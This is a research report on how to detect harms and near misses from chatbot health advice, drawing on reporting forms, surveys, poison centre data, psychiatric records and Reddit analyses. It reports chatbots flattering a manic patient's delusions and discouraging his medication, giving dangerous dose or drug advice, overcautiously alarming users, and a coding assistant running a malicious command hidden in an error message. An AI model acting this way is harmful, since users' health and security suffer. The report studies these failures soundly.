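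Few consumers report problems to a government agency. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of people who had problems with products reported them to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency, with some reporting to more than one. The poll concerned ordinary consumer products, but if chatbot users behave similarly, most of their complaints go to the company that runs the chatbot, where the public can't see them. Multiplying the FTC's 93 complaints by some factor would still be a poor way to estimate the total, because people probably write to a regulator about different problems from those they report with a button in the chatbot, and the poll counted only people who knew they had a problem.

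### One form for several recipients

OpenAI both develops and provides ChatGPT, but many other products run on a model that somebody else built. A user may not know who is responsible for a bad answer, and several chatbots may have the same flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems and then built a public form to connect them. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

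The table gives their main findings, with FLARE-AI for comparison. The audit covered companies, incident databases and three bodies that coordinate responses to security problems: CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, the US government's CISA, and MITRE, a non-profit. AVID is a public database of AI vulnerabilities, and 0DIN is a Mozilla programme that pays people who find flaws in AI systems.

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
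|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, security form | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
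| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN | Flaws and incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Flaws and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | Flaws and incidents | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework | Flaws and incidents | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Flaws and incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues identified five design problems:

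- **Finding the form.** Even experienced AI researchers often didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied. They were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous and whether anyone would publish their report.
- **Knowing what counts.** Each system accepts different things and classifies them differently. Google's security programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and it directs reports of harmful content elsewhere.
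- **Collecting the right details.** To fix a fault, developers want to know the model, the version, how the person reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the country. Most forms record only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.
- **Passing reports on.** The researchers found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors whose systems may have the same flaw.
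- **Handling illegal material.** Merely possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime, even as evidence of what a chatbot produced, but few forms warn the reporter.

An ordinary ChatGPT user would report bad advice on the content form, which does poorly in this comparison. It covers only eight of the nearly 30 kinds of information the researchers looked for, and OpenAI has no stated process for sharing the reports or making them public. The security forms would mostly be the wrong place to report bad advice such as a wrong dose, which is not usually a security flaw.

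FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the material is illegal, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The software uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and to choose which further fields to show. Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can add steps to reproduce the flaw or a session identifier that would help the company find the conversation in its logs.

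The software then turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file. It suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, a security coordinator and an incident database, based on the system and type of flaw. The reporter chooses recipients and sends the report to all of them at once, or just downloads the file. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy. The design also lets recipients send the reporter status updates, which would improve on what CCDH's researchers received.

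A near miss does not fit this scheme well. Suppose a patient's sister drives her to hospital despite a chatbot's reassurance, and nobody is hurt. If the sister reports this, her truthful answer to the question about harm is no. If nobody could misuse the flaw on purpose either, the software files a hazard report, as it would for a flaw that a tester found. The sister could explain what happened in the description, but someone counting reports by type could not tell her case from the tester's. One of the routing rules sends realised harms to incident databases, so her report might reach those databases only if she selected them herself.

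*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that when FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026, the demonstration version delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it gave the reporter a list of suitable recipients and a file to download. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how one of these routes should work. CERT/CC receives the report through VINCE, its platform for software vulnerabilities. Its specialists review the report and, if they think it is justified, contact the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number. This could help a great deal with a weakness that many products share, but it is less clear that security specialists would pursue a wrong answer about a child's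 fever.

There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for fields that require specialist knowledge. Ordinary users may behave differently from security researchers, who look for flaws and know when they have found one.

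### Why a near miss gives little reason to report

A better form can make reporting easier, but users can't report bad advice if they don't realize it was wrong. Someone who took a double dose of painkiller on a chatbot's advice and felt fine may even give the answer a thumbs-up. A company that judged its chatbot by these ratings would count a near miss as a success.

Users who do recognise bad advice have little to gain from reporting it. A patient who dismisses a suggestion to drink urine can simply close the app. A pharmacist who intercepts the advice may not know that it came from a chatbot. Reports from witnesses can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff contributed most to discovering new incidents, but reports from patients and families also helped.

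Reports may also skew towards false alarms because users are more likely to notice them. A person whom a chatbot sends to hospital unnecessarily learns from a doctor that nothing is wrong, and may be angry about the bill, but a person whom it wrongly reassures and who recovers anyway doesn't find out that the advice was wrong. A company that relied on complaints from people who came to no lasting harm might therefore hear mostly about excessive caution and make the chatbot more reassuring, which would lead it to miss more dangers.

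### Asking a sample of people

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they can include people who would never file a complaint, and they provide a denominator. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found that 32% of US adults used AI for health information and advice, including 29% who had asked about physical health in the past year and 16% who had asked about mental health. KFF polled 1,343 adults online and by telephone between 24 February and 2 March 2026, with a margin of error of three percentage points. These results don't show how many users were harmed.

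The Canadian Medical Association asked about harm. According to a summary in The Gentle Light, the polling firm Abacus Data surveyed 5,001 Canadians online in early November 2025. Global News reported that about half used AI search results or services such as ChatGPT for health information, and around 38% used ChatGPT for treatment advice, although only 27% trusted AI to give accurate health information. People who followed AI's advice were "five times more likely to say" they had an adverse reaction or negative effect on their health as a result.

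The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) reported that people who followed AI's advice were five times more likely to experience harms, which presented self-reported harms as actual ones. By April, CP24 (2026) was quoting the CMA's president, Margot Burnell, as saying that people who follow online advice have five times the risk of "reporting self-harm". If she was referring to the same survey, she presumably meant self-reported harm, not deliberate self-injury.

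Even the original wording doesn't show that the advice caused the harm. People who are already ill have more reason to follow medical advice from any source, and they are more likely to get worse whatever they do. As an invented example, suppose that half of the people who follow an AI's advice are seriously ill, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Suppose also that a fifth of seriously ill people get worse over a year and nobody else does. Then 10% of the followers would get worse, compared with 2% of the others. The followers would be five times as likely to report getting worse even if all the advice were harmless.

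People also misjudge causes. Someone who feels sick after taking the right antibiotic may blame the chatbot that suggested seeing a doctor, while someone whose cancer went untreated after a chatbot's false reassurance may blame only the cancer. People who never followed any advice cannot report harm "as a result" of it, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the wording of the question. A ratio of five could also mean 5% against 1% or 50% against 10%, which would be very different findings.

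A question about negative effects also leaves out near misses, which by definition cause no harm. The same survey found that 64% of respondents had seen online health information that they later learned was false or misleading, which is closer to a near miss. But this figure covers the whole internet, not just chatbots, and much of the information may have been trivial or something nobody would have acted on.

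A British survey asked people what a chatbot had done, which they could answer without knowing enough medicine to recognise an error. King's Health Partners (2026), a group of London hospitals and a university, reported that 15% of the public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another National Health Service provider. Of those who had sought health advice from AI, 20% said that it had not encouraged them to seek a professional opinion. Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice* reports that the polling firm Focaldata questioned 2,093 UK adults from an online panel between 24 and 30 March 2026. Some respondents may have forgotten a line of standard advice at the end of a reply. Many of the 20% may also have had only a minor illness such as a cold, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots missed a danger.

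A survey designed to find near misses would need to ask what the chatbot advised, whether the person followed it, whether anyone stopped them, and how they learned the advice was wrong. Letting respondents consult the saved conversation would help. Even then, the survey would miss people who still believed the advice, unless a clinician assessed the answers.

Doctors are better placed than patients to recognise bad advice. CP24 reported that the CMA surveyed 645 doctors between 6 and 13 April 2026. McGill University's *Expert* (2026) reports that 97% had stepped in "to prevent harm or address consequences" when patients acted on bad health information from the internet, including advice from AI. That wording combines intercepted near misses with actual harm, and chatbots with other online sources. It also counts a doctor who has intervened once the same as one who intervenes every week.

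## Poison centre calls and clinical records

People usually call a poison centre because of a substance, so they may call without having noticed that a chatbot's advice was wrong. They also tend to call before they know whether they will become ill, and many never do. Poison centres therefore keep records of harmless exposures, which few other medical services do. Hospital and psychiatric notes cover people who are already ill, but they can describe a patient's condition over weeks or months. In both settings, staff rarely ask about chatbots, and they tend to record any answer in free text that nobody counts.

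### How a call becomes a record

The nurse, pharmacist or doctor who answers a call first works out how dangerous the exposure is. Craig Smollin, medical director of the San Francisco division of the California Poison Control System, said in Lassen News' *Asking AI ‘Is this dangerous?’ can carry real risks* that the risk depends on age, weight, dosage, timing and the exact product. The specialist then advises the caller to stay at home or go to hospital, and may ring back to check on the patient. In Virginia, nearly 90% of people who call the Blue Ridge Poison Center from home can stay there, according to UVA Health's *Why Poison Centers, Not AI, Are Safest for Helping With Potential Poisonings*. Some will have mild symptoms, but most of these exposures presumably do little or no harm.

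American poison centres send their records to the National Poison Data System (NPDS). America's Poison Centers' *NPDS Frequently Asked Questions* explains that specialists try to identify the substance down to the brand or manufacturer. They look it up in Poisindex, a database of more than 483,000 products. Each product has its own code and belongs to one of about 1,000 broader categories, so an analyst can search for one brand of painkiller or for every painkiller of that type. Other fields cover the patient's age and sex, the amount taken, the reason for the exposure and the treatment. The *NPDS Coding Users' Manual* (2014), which the association issued under its earlier name, AAPCC, also has sections on where the patient was treated and on the medical outcome.

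Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much painkiller to give his daughter, gives her the double dose it recommends, then has doubts and rings the poison centre. The specialist works out that the dose is too small to hurt her, and phones the next day to confirm that she is well. The centre now has a record of the substance, the amount and the outcome, which is more than an incident database usually has for a near miss. But unless the father mentions the chatbot and the specialist writes it down, the record looks like that of any other dosing mistake.

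NPDS does not seem to have a field for AI advice. Published descriptions of its fields list none, though they are years old and the association may have added one since. No poison centre in the United States, France or Belgium appears to have published a count of calls in which AI advice played a part.

Once poison centre staff record something under a code, researchers can track it for years. In *Invisible Victims*, von Fabeck, Glaizal and colleagues used the French national database to study children's exposure to cocaine from 2020 to 2024. America's Poison Centers can also add a new product to its database for immediate use during an outbreak. A product code would not suit a chatbot well, because a chatbot is not a substance, but a separate question about AI would not be hard to add.

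However, a yes-or-no answer about AI use would give researchers little information, because people consult chatbots at different points. The father asked before the exposure, and the answer led to it. Other people ask afterwards to find out whether they are in danger. Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a pregnant woman of 32 who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. It told her to ring the poison centre, where specialists considered the medicine and the stage of her pregnancy. This was good advice, not a near miss, but a yes-or-no answer would record her case the same way as the father's. A useful form would record whether the person consulted AI before or after the exposure, which product they used, what it advised, and whether they followed the advice.

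Busy staff may not have time for four more questions. Software could do part of the work if the centre records its calls. In *Use of large language models to optimize poison center charting* (2024), researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 anonymised transcripts of consultations between hospitals and a poison centre. The program summarised them and put details such as vital signs, test results and treatments into tables. A similar program could search old calls for mentions of AI, but it would find only the callers who happened to mention it.

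### The surge in French calls in 2026

The French poison centres are the clearest example so far of AI advice affecting a medical service, although most of the calls they described were false alarms. Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026), a report by the news agency Agence France-Presse, focuses on the Paris centre, one of eight in the country, which handles about 40,000 poisonings a year. Its director, Jérôme Langrand, said calls had risen sharply since 23 July, when Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. At times the increase exceeded 100%.

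Staff at the Paris poison centre were still taking calls about painkiller overdoses and children who had swallowed soap, but people were also asking whether they could eat a yogurt a day past its date or a salad after finding a slug in it. Langrand said that in half of calls or more, callers said they had consulted Google or ChatGPT. Some apologised for ringing about something that seemed trivial to them, and explained that the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

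The Marseille poison centre was under even more strain, with calls doubling since July to about 200 a day, according to *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* (Antipov, 2026). A junior doctor gave the typical example of a caller who finds an insect in a cabbage, removes it, then washes, cooks and eats the cabbage.

These calls can endanger other people by delaying urgent calls. The Marseille centre receives about 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 in the evening, and has only one member of staff on duty at night. Emergency doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. The centre's director, Katharina von Fabeck, warned that waiting could have serious consequences for such patients, though she did not describe a case in which it had. If a false alarm about a slug caused such a delay,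 it could harm a patient who might never have used a chatbot, and hardly anyone would be able to trace the connection.

The centres can't simply turn worried people away, because someone who has taken too much paracetamol may feel well on the first day while the drug is damaging their liver. A recorded message asking callers without symptoms to ring back during working hours could therefore put off someone who needs treatment. Antipov writes that the specialists don't want to discourage calls because they might miss a real poisoning. The specialists have instead asked the AI companies to improve their chatbots' answers.

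### Whether Google's summaries caused the surge

Noovo Info gives percentage increases for four cities in July and August together. GESTE's *Déploiement d’AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026), a statement by French publishers, dates Google's launch to 22 July, a day earlier than Langrand did. On that date, the summaries were available for 41 of the 62 days. If they caused the whole increase, calls must have risen by considerably more than the published percentages once they appeared. The last two columns of the table give the implied rise, assuming that calls would otherwise have stayed level.

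| Centre | Increase over July and August | Increase needed from 22 July | Extra calls as a share of all calls from 22 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | 51% | 77% | 44% |
| Lyon | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Toulouse | 22% | 33% | 25% |
| Marseille | 78% | 118% | 54% |

The calculated increases are believable. Langrand spoke of rises of more than 100% in Paris, and von Fabeck said that calls in Marseille had recently risen by 140%. Daily figures would be a much better test. A jump at all eight centres within days of the launch would be hard to explain without it, whereas a steady climb since the spring would mean Google could not be the only cause.

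The differences between cities are harder to explain, because Google launched the summaries nationally, yet the increase in Marseille was more than three times that in Toulouse. Perhaps the summaries gave some centres' telephone numbers more often. The counts might also include repeat calls, in which case one person who tried a busy line three times would add three calls, and the most overloaded centres would appear to have the largest increases. AI could still have had an effect in either case, but a city's percentage would be a poor measure of how many people it had alarmed.

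The season could also have contributed. In summer, people get stung and try unfamiliar plants. They also travel to the coast, so Marseille and Bordeaux may have had more people in them. Noovo Info does not specify whether the centres compared July and August with the same months of 2025 or with the spring, and a comparison with the spring would include any seasonal rise.

There was no general rush for urgent medical help. SOS Médecins is a network of French doctors who provide urgent care, often at the patient's home. Santé publique France's *Bulletin du réseau SOS Médecins* (2026) recorded a 20% fall in the network's activity among children in the week of 20 to 26 July, compared with the week before, and no real change among people aged 15 to 74. The following week, the agency found another fall among children and little change in the 15–74 group. In mid-August, it recorded more cases of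 heatstroke and insect stings, but overall activity was still stable in most age groups. These doctors see few poisonings, so the comparison is only a rough check, but it makes a nationwide wave of illness or anxiety an unlikely explanation.

Mushroom poisonings are a more obvious possible cause of the autumn calls. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reported 211 in October in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, the region around Bordeaux, or about seven a day. Even if every case had led to a call and Marseille's region had as many cases, they would account for only a small part of an increase of 100 or more calls a day. The 211 cases are all the recorded poisonings, not just those in which an app misled someone, although the poisonings are attributed to AI in Leduc's headline and health authorities have told people not to use mushroom-recognition apps.

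The estimate that half of callers had consulted Google or ChatGPT comes from what staff remember callers telling them. It may not be evidence that AI caused the surge, because people were searching the internet before ringing poison centres long before 2026. Safety+Health's *Poison control centers* quotes James Mowry, lead author of an earlier American annual report, as fearing that people were turning to the internet for information about poisons. If calls doubled and AI prompted all the extra ones, half of all callers would have consulted it, which matches the estimate. But if half of French callers were already searching Google before July, the estimate would be no help in identifying the cause. Staff are also more likely to remember callers who mentioned a search than those who didn't.

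Langrand's estimate also combines Google with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been available for more than three years before the surge, so if AI was responsible, the timing points to Google. Google's new AI Overviews summaries appear without anyone asking for them, whereas a person has to choose to consult a chatbot. But Google launched AI Mode, a conversational form of search much closer to a chatbot, on the same day as AI Overviews. A caller who says "Google told me to ring" could mean either of these or an ordinary web page.

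Google's launch is still the most likely main cause. The timing fits, callers in Paris said that AI had given them the number, and neither the season nor mushrooms seems able to explain a doubling. The size of the effect and the part chatbots played in it are much less certain. The centres may already have better evidence, because their staff code every call. If AI caused the surge, most of the extra calls should be requests for information or involve barely toxic substances, and the number of serious poisonings should have changed little.

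### Belgium a year earlier

The Belgian poison centre noticed the same kinds of call but was not overwhelmed by them. Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* describes calls prompted by AI platforms as a notable development. Some referrals were very appropriate, while others concerned situations with no risk of poisoning. Other callers had read about poisoning on an AI platform and wanted an expert to confirm what they had read.

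Intercepted near misses are most likely to come from people who call to check what they have read. If the AI was wrong and the caller had not yet acted on its advice, the specialist could prevent the harm and learn what the advice had been. The centre did not publish how many calls of each kind it received, so there is no way to tell whether these cases were common.

The centre received 64,775 contacts in 2025, or 177 a day, second only to the pandemic year of 2020, but calls rose only 1.33% from 2024. If Belgians could already see Google's summaries for much of 2025, the small rise would be evidence against the idea that such summaries always cause a surge in calls to poison centres. The French surge might then have owed more to the wording of the summaries in 2026, or to how prominently they displayed a telephone number. If the summaries reached Belgium later, the comparison is much weaker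 evidence.

Belgium's poison centre has been receiving fewer requests for information that don't involve an exposure, with 5,930 in 2025. The centre credits its social media, press coverage and new website, though the website opened only on 1 December and can hardly explain a fall over the whole year. Chatbots may have been answering some of the questions people used to ask the centre, but nobody knows how many of those answers were right.

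### People who never call

A poison centre gets calls from people a chatbot has alarmed, but not from people it has reassured. Suppose 1,000 people with trivial exposures and ten with dangerous ones ask a chatbot instead of calling the centre, and it tells them all not to worry. The centre would get 1,010 fewer calls and might conclude that the chatbot was helping. It did help the 1,000 people with trivial exposures, but it wrongly reassured the other ten.

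The French evidence is therefore one-sided. The same system can be too cautious about one question and not cautious enough about another, so poison centre staff who saw only the surge might wrongly think that AI was far too cautious. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported that Google removed its AI summaries for two searches about normal liver test results in January 2026, after *The Guardian* found some of its health information misleading. Someone who read that their worrying liver result was normal would have no reason to call anyone.

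People usually learn of a missed danger only after it causes harm. In *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, Drummond mentions an older man in Japan who picked mushrooms, grilled them after AI told him they were edible, and began vomiting within half an hour. In California, a 19-year-old died after taking Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. ChatGPT had assured him that the combination would smooth out his high. Others may have taken the same two drugs on similar advice and survived. Poison centre calls are confidential, but a drug user may not know that and may find it easier to ask a chatbot.

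A New Jersey study shows how to learn about people who don't call a poison centre, although it did not involve chatbots. Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* describes how Liam McLoughlin and colleagues began with 1,436 children under six whom hospital emergency departments had reported to the state's poison centre in 2022. All had accidental exposures, and none of their families had called the centre first. The researchers also excluded children whom a doctor, an urgent care centre or the ambulance service had sent to hospital.

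Two toxicologists independently reviewed 348 randomly chosen cases. They saw only what a parent could have said over the telephone: the child's age, the suspected substance and a short description of the incident. On that basis, they judged that 38% of the children definitely did not need to go to hospital and another 27% probably did not. In a 1983 study, 63% of similar visits were judged unnecessary, close to the combined 65% here.

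The researchers limited what the reviewers saw, which avoided the common error of calling a visit unnecessary because the child turned out to be fine. The parents had to decide without knowing that. In studies of chatbot answers, reviewers should likewise judge from what the user typed whether "stay at home" was safe advice, before they learn what happened to the patient.

Every child in the sample went to hospital, so it still leaves out the cases that matter most for finding missed dangers. A child whose parents stayed at home because a chatbot had reassured them would appear only if the parents later changed their minds. The study also depended on hospitals reporting cases to the centre, and they may have been less likely to report a child who was obviously well. If so, the true share of unnecessary visits would be higher than 65%.

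Researchers could adapt the design by having emergency staff ask every patient with a suspected poisoning whether they had consulted AI, and whether it had advised them to come in or wait. Cases in which patients followed a chatbot's advice to wait and suffered no lasting harm would be near misses that no poison centre had heard about. Researchers would have to survey the general public or examine chatbot conversations to find people who never sought medical help.

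### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Clinical notes can reveal a different kind of case, in which a patient who is already ill mentions a chatbot to a doctor or nurse. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the electronic records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The search covered more than 10.7 million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the services between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* presents the results.

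The researchers searched for 22 terms: "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants or misspellings of each. They used ChatGPT to suggest the misspellings. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and decided whether the chatbot might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, for example by reinforcing a delusion, helping someone with an eating disorder count calories, or answering questions about suicide methods. They discussed any disagreements.

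The clinical notes showed possible harm from chatbot use in 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The other 16 fell into seven smaller categories, including mania and obsessive behaviour. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

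Not all of the 38 patients were harmed. The researchers' criterion covers both harms and near misses. A patient who asked a chatbot about suicide methods but did not act on the answer might count as a near miss, while one whose delusions became worse after weeks of conversation might have been harmed. Danish privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual patients or giving exact numbers for the smallest groups, so outsiders can't sort the cases themselves. A developer would learn that delusions were a problem, but not which chatbot answers had made them worse.

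The search could find a case only if a member of staff heard about the patient's chatbot use and wrote down one of the 22 search terms. Nobody had told staff to ask every patient about it. The search would have missed a note that a man "had been talking to an AI", or one that named only Gemini or Claude. Østergaard called the results "the tip of the iceberg" and partly attributed the rise in matching notes over time to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

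Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, but this is not the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients. The denominator includes people who never used a chatbot and people whose only contact with the services came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The numerator leaves out cases that staff did not hear about or record. It may also include patients whom the chatbot did not harm, because emerging psychosis may itself lead someone to talk to a chatbot a great deal. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower, although Østergaard expects that many more cases went undetected.

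Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot gives 30%, which is no better as a rate because staff are more likely to record that a patient believes ChatGPT is sending secret messages than that the patient used it to draft a job application. To measure a real rate, staff would have to ask a defined group of patients the same questions about chatbot use, then follow both those who used chatbots and those who did not.

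OpenAI has also published a figure of 0.07%, for the share of its weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania, but the two numbers are unrelated. OpenAI's figure comes from automated analysis of a week's conversations, and it counts users who seem to be ill, whether or not ChatGPT did anything wrong.

### What a single transcript adds

A detailed case report can include details that the Danish study had to leave out. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history whose partner and friend brought him to a London emergency department. About a week earlier, he had taken a large amount of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights, and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He had also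 been talking to ChatGPT at length.

The patient later gave the doctors a transcript, which began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. In it, ChatGPT sensibly told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of its replies encouraged him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", one of its answers was "Your brain isn’t fried. It’s finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it told him that people with mania usually lose insight, and suggested that his seeking care was a strength.

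Emergency department doctors prescribed him olanzapine, an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused, citing its advice. The doctors detained him under mental health law, and after admission he agreed to take the drug. His care plan included "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded.

The transcript includes details that an incident database usually lacks, such as the patient's questions, the chatbot's replies, the model version (GPT-4o), and the patient's condition and outcome. Investigators can see that the chatbot gave the advice on medication while the patient was asking about mania and why he was in hospital. A developer could test whether a newer model makes the same mistake in the same situation. The patient tried something similar when he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that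 he speak to a doctor or other health professional.

This case is hard to classify as a near miss or a harm event. If we consider only the advice to refuse olanzapine, the case looks like an intercepted near miss, because hospital staff soon persuaded him to take it. He later stopped taking it during a voluntary stay at a private hospital, and recovered anyway. If we consider the whole conversation, the chatbot may have strengthened his delusions and led to his detention, which would be a harm event. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause, and say they can't determine how much ChatGPT contributed, if at all. They also can't rule out that he had asked for such enthusiastic replies in another chat they did not see.

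One case can't show how often this happens, and the cases doctors publish tend to be dramatic. Shah and Morrin found only two earlier clinical case reports. One was the bromide poisoning, and the other, by Pierre and colleagues, described a medical professional who came to believe she was in contact with a dead relative through ChatGPT. A patient who asked a chatbot about olanzapine, read that it was harmful and took it anyway would be a clear near miss, but few doctors would publish the case.

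Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians ask patients which AI models they use, how often and for what purpose. If every psychiatric service asked these questions and recorded the answers in fixed fields, a repeat of the Danish study would not depend on what staff happened to write down. To find near misses, staff would also need to ask whether a chatbot had ever advised the patient against treatment, and what the patient did next.

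Mountain rescue teams, crisis lines and pharmacists presumably also intercept some bad advice, but it is unclear whether any have published figures comparable with the French or Danish ones. Figures from pharmacists would be especially useful, because a customer who asks for two medicines that are dangerous together has usually not taken them yet.

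## Searching forums and social media

Some people who doubt a chatbot's answer ask strangers about it online. A post such as "ChatGPT told me to stop my tablets before the operation and I nearly did" (an invented example) describes, in the user's own words, a near miss that no hospital, poison centre or regulator would hear about. The user may want reassurance or just a laugh, and can post without finding a complaints form or claiming an injury.

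Forum threads can also record someone catching bad advice before it causes harm. On r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, a user might post a chatbot's dosing advice before following it, and a doctor might reply that the dose is dangerous.

Research on medicines suggests that people post about events too minor to report officially. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on AskaPatient.com with reports to the FDA. For pain linked to the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of the events in the reviews were serious, compared with 38.2% in the FDA reports. Mild pain is a harm rather than a near miss, but people who post about it may also post about near misses.

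### From a forum post to a case

A search for near misses could follow these steps:

1. Choose forums where people discuss their health, chatbots or both.
2. Collect the posts, their dates and the replies.
3. Keep the posts that contain certain keywords, such as the name of a chatbot and a word about health.
4. Have a language model decide whether each remaining post describes potentially harmful advice that a real user received.
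5. Group copies and retellings of the same event.
6. Have two people independently check a sample of the posts that the model accepted and a sample of those it rejected.
7. Extract what the user asked, what the chatbot advised, what the user did and what harm the user suffered, and mark anything the post leaves out as unknown.

The last step separates near misses from harm events. If a post ends before the outcome is clear, the researchers should leave it unclassified.

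A search can lose near misses at every step. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* (Kim, Parkhouse and Leung, 2026) searched two Reddit forums for posts that named an AI tool and contained "health", "symptom", "doctor" or "medical". The invented post about tablets contains none of those four words, so this search would have missed it. The search also picked up irrelevant posts because "GPT" matches SGPT, the abbreviation for a liver test. A longer list of keywords would find more cases, but also more irrelevant posts for the model to remove.

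The choice of forum matters too. Kim and colleagues kept 42% of the keyword-matched posts from r/AskDocs but only 11% of those from r/ChatGPT, a much larger forum for discussing the chatbot.

The researchers left out replies because they were studying users' own experiences. A search for near misses would need the replies, which may contain a doctor's warning or the user's later report of what happened. The researchers also excluded posts about another person's use of AI, which would remove, for example, a daughter's account of how she stopped her father from following a chatbot's advice.

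### First-hand accounts, opinions and old news

Kim and colleagues started with 1,822 posts from the year to the end of October 2025. One researcher screened them all, removing opinions, advertisements, questions about pets and posts with too little detail. This left 291 posts, written by 286 people. A second researcher independently coded 58 of these. Agreement across all 47 codes was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

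The posts showed people using AI before, after and sometimes instead of professional care. One person got medical tests on their own at ChatGPT's suggestion. Another was reluctant to follow its advice to go to the emergency room, partly because of worries about workers' compensation. If that person needed urgent care, the chatbot's advice was right and ignoring it was the danger. Kim and colleagues did not assess whether the AI's advice was medically sound, so the number of near misses among the 291 accounts is unknown. A clinician could review the accounts and identify at least some of the near misses.

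Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search so far. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, they collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a Gemini model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, summarise them and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Two researchers checked 100 of the summaries and judged that 93% described a harm that was in the post.

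More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer. User frustration was the most common category, at 45% of posts, followed by errors and fabrications at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. A post could belong to several categories.

This definition of harm is much broader than injury or loss. One user confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot, deleted the account, and was "terrified" that the conversations would leak. The post describes real distress but no leak or dangerous answer. In another post, a coding assistant ran a malicious command hidden in an error message and gave a hacker access to the user's computer, which is a harm event. The model recorded who was affected and how serious the writer seemed to think the harm was, but not whether anyone had followed a chatbot's advice. Rowe and colleagues have released their prompts, so other researchers could add a question about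 this and run the search again.

For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments about seven families of chatbots, and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments after filtering. A language model sorted these into the seven risk categories of a US government framework and copied out the passage that supported each label. It chose the right category for 87% of a sample of 200 that the researchers had coded by hand. Unreliable answers were the most common problem.

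If the supporting passage is copied out, a reviewer can quickly check whether the writer experienced the failure or only worried about it. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, a 2025 analysis of Reddit discussions about mental health, quotes a user who asked "what if" ChatGPT said something "totally off" during a difficult moment. A model used to find dangerous advice might flag that sentence, even though nothing had happened. A search covering August 2025 would presumably also find many posts about the bromide poisoning by people other than the patient.

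First-hand accounts can be a small part of the posts a search collects. *Frictionless Love* (2026) began with 248,830 posts from seven forums about AI companions and extracted 8,207 accounts of people's interactions with them, or about 3%.

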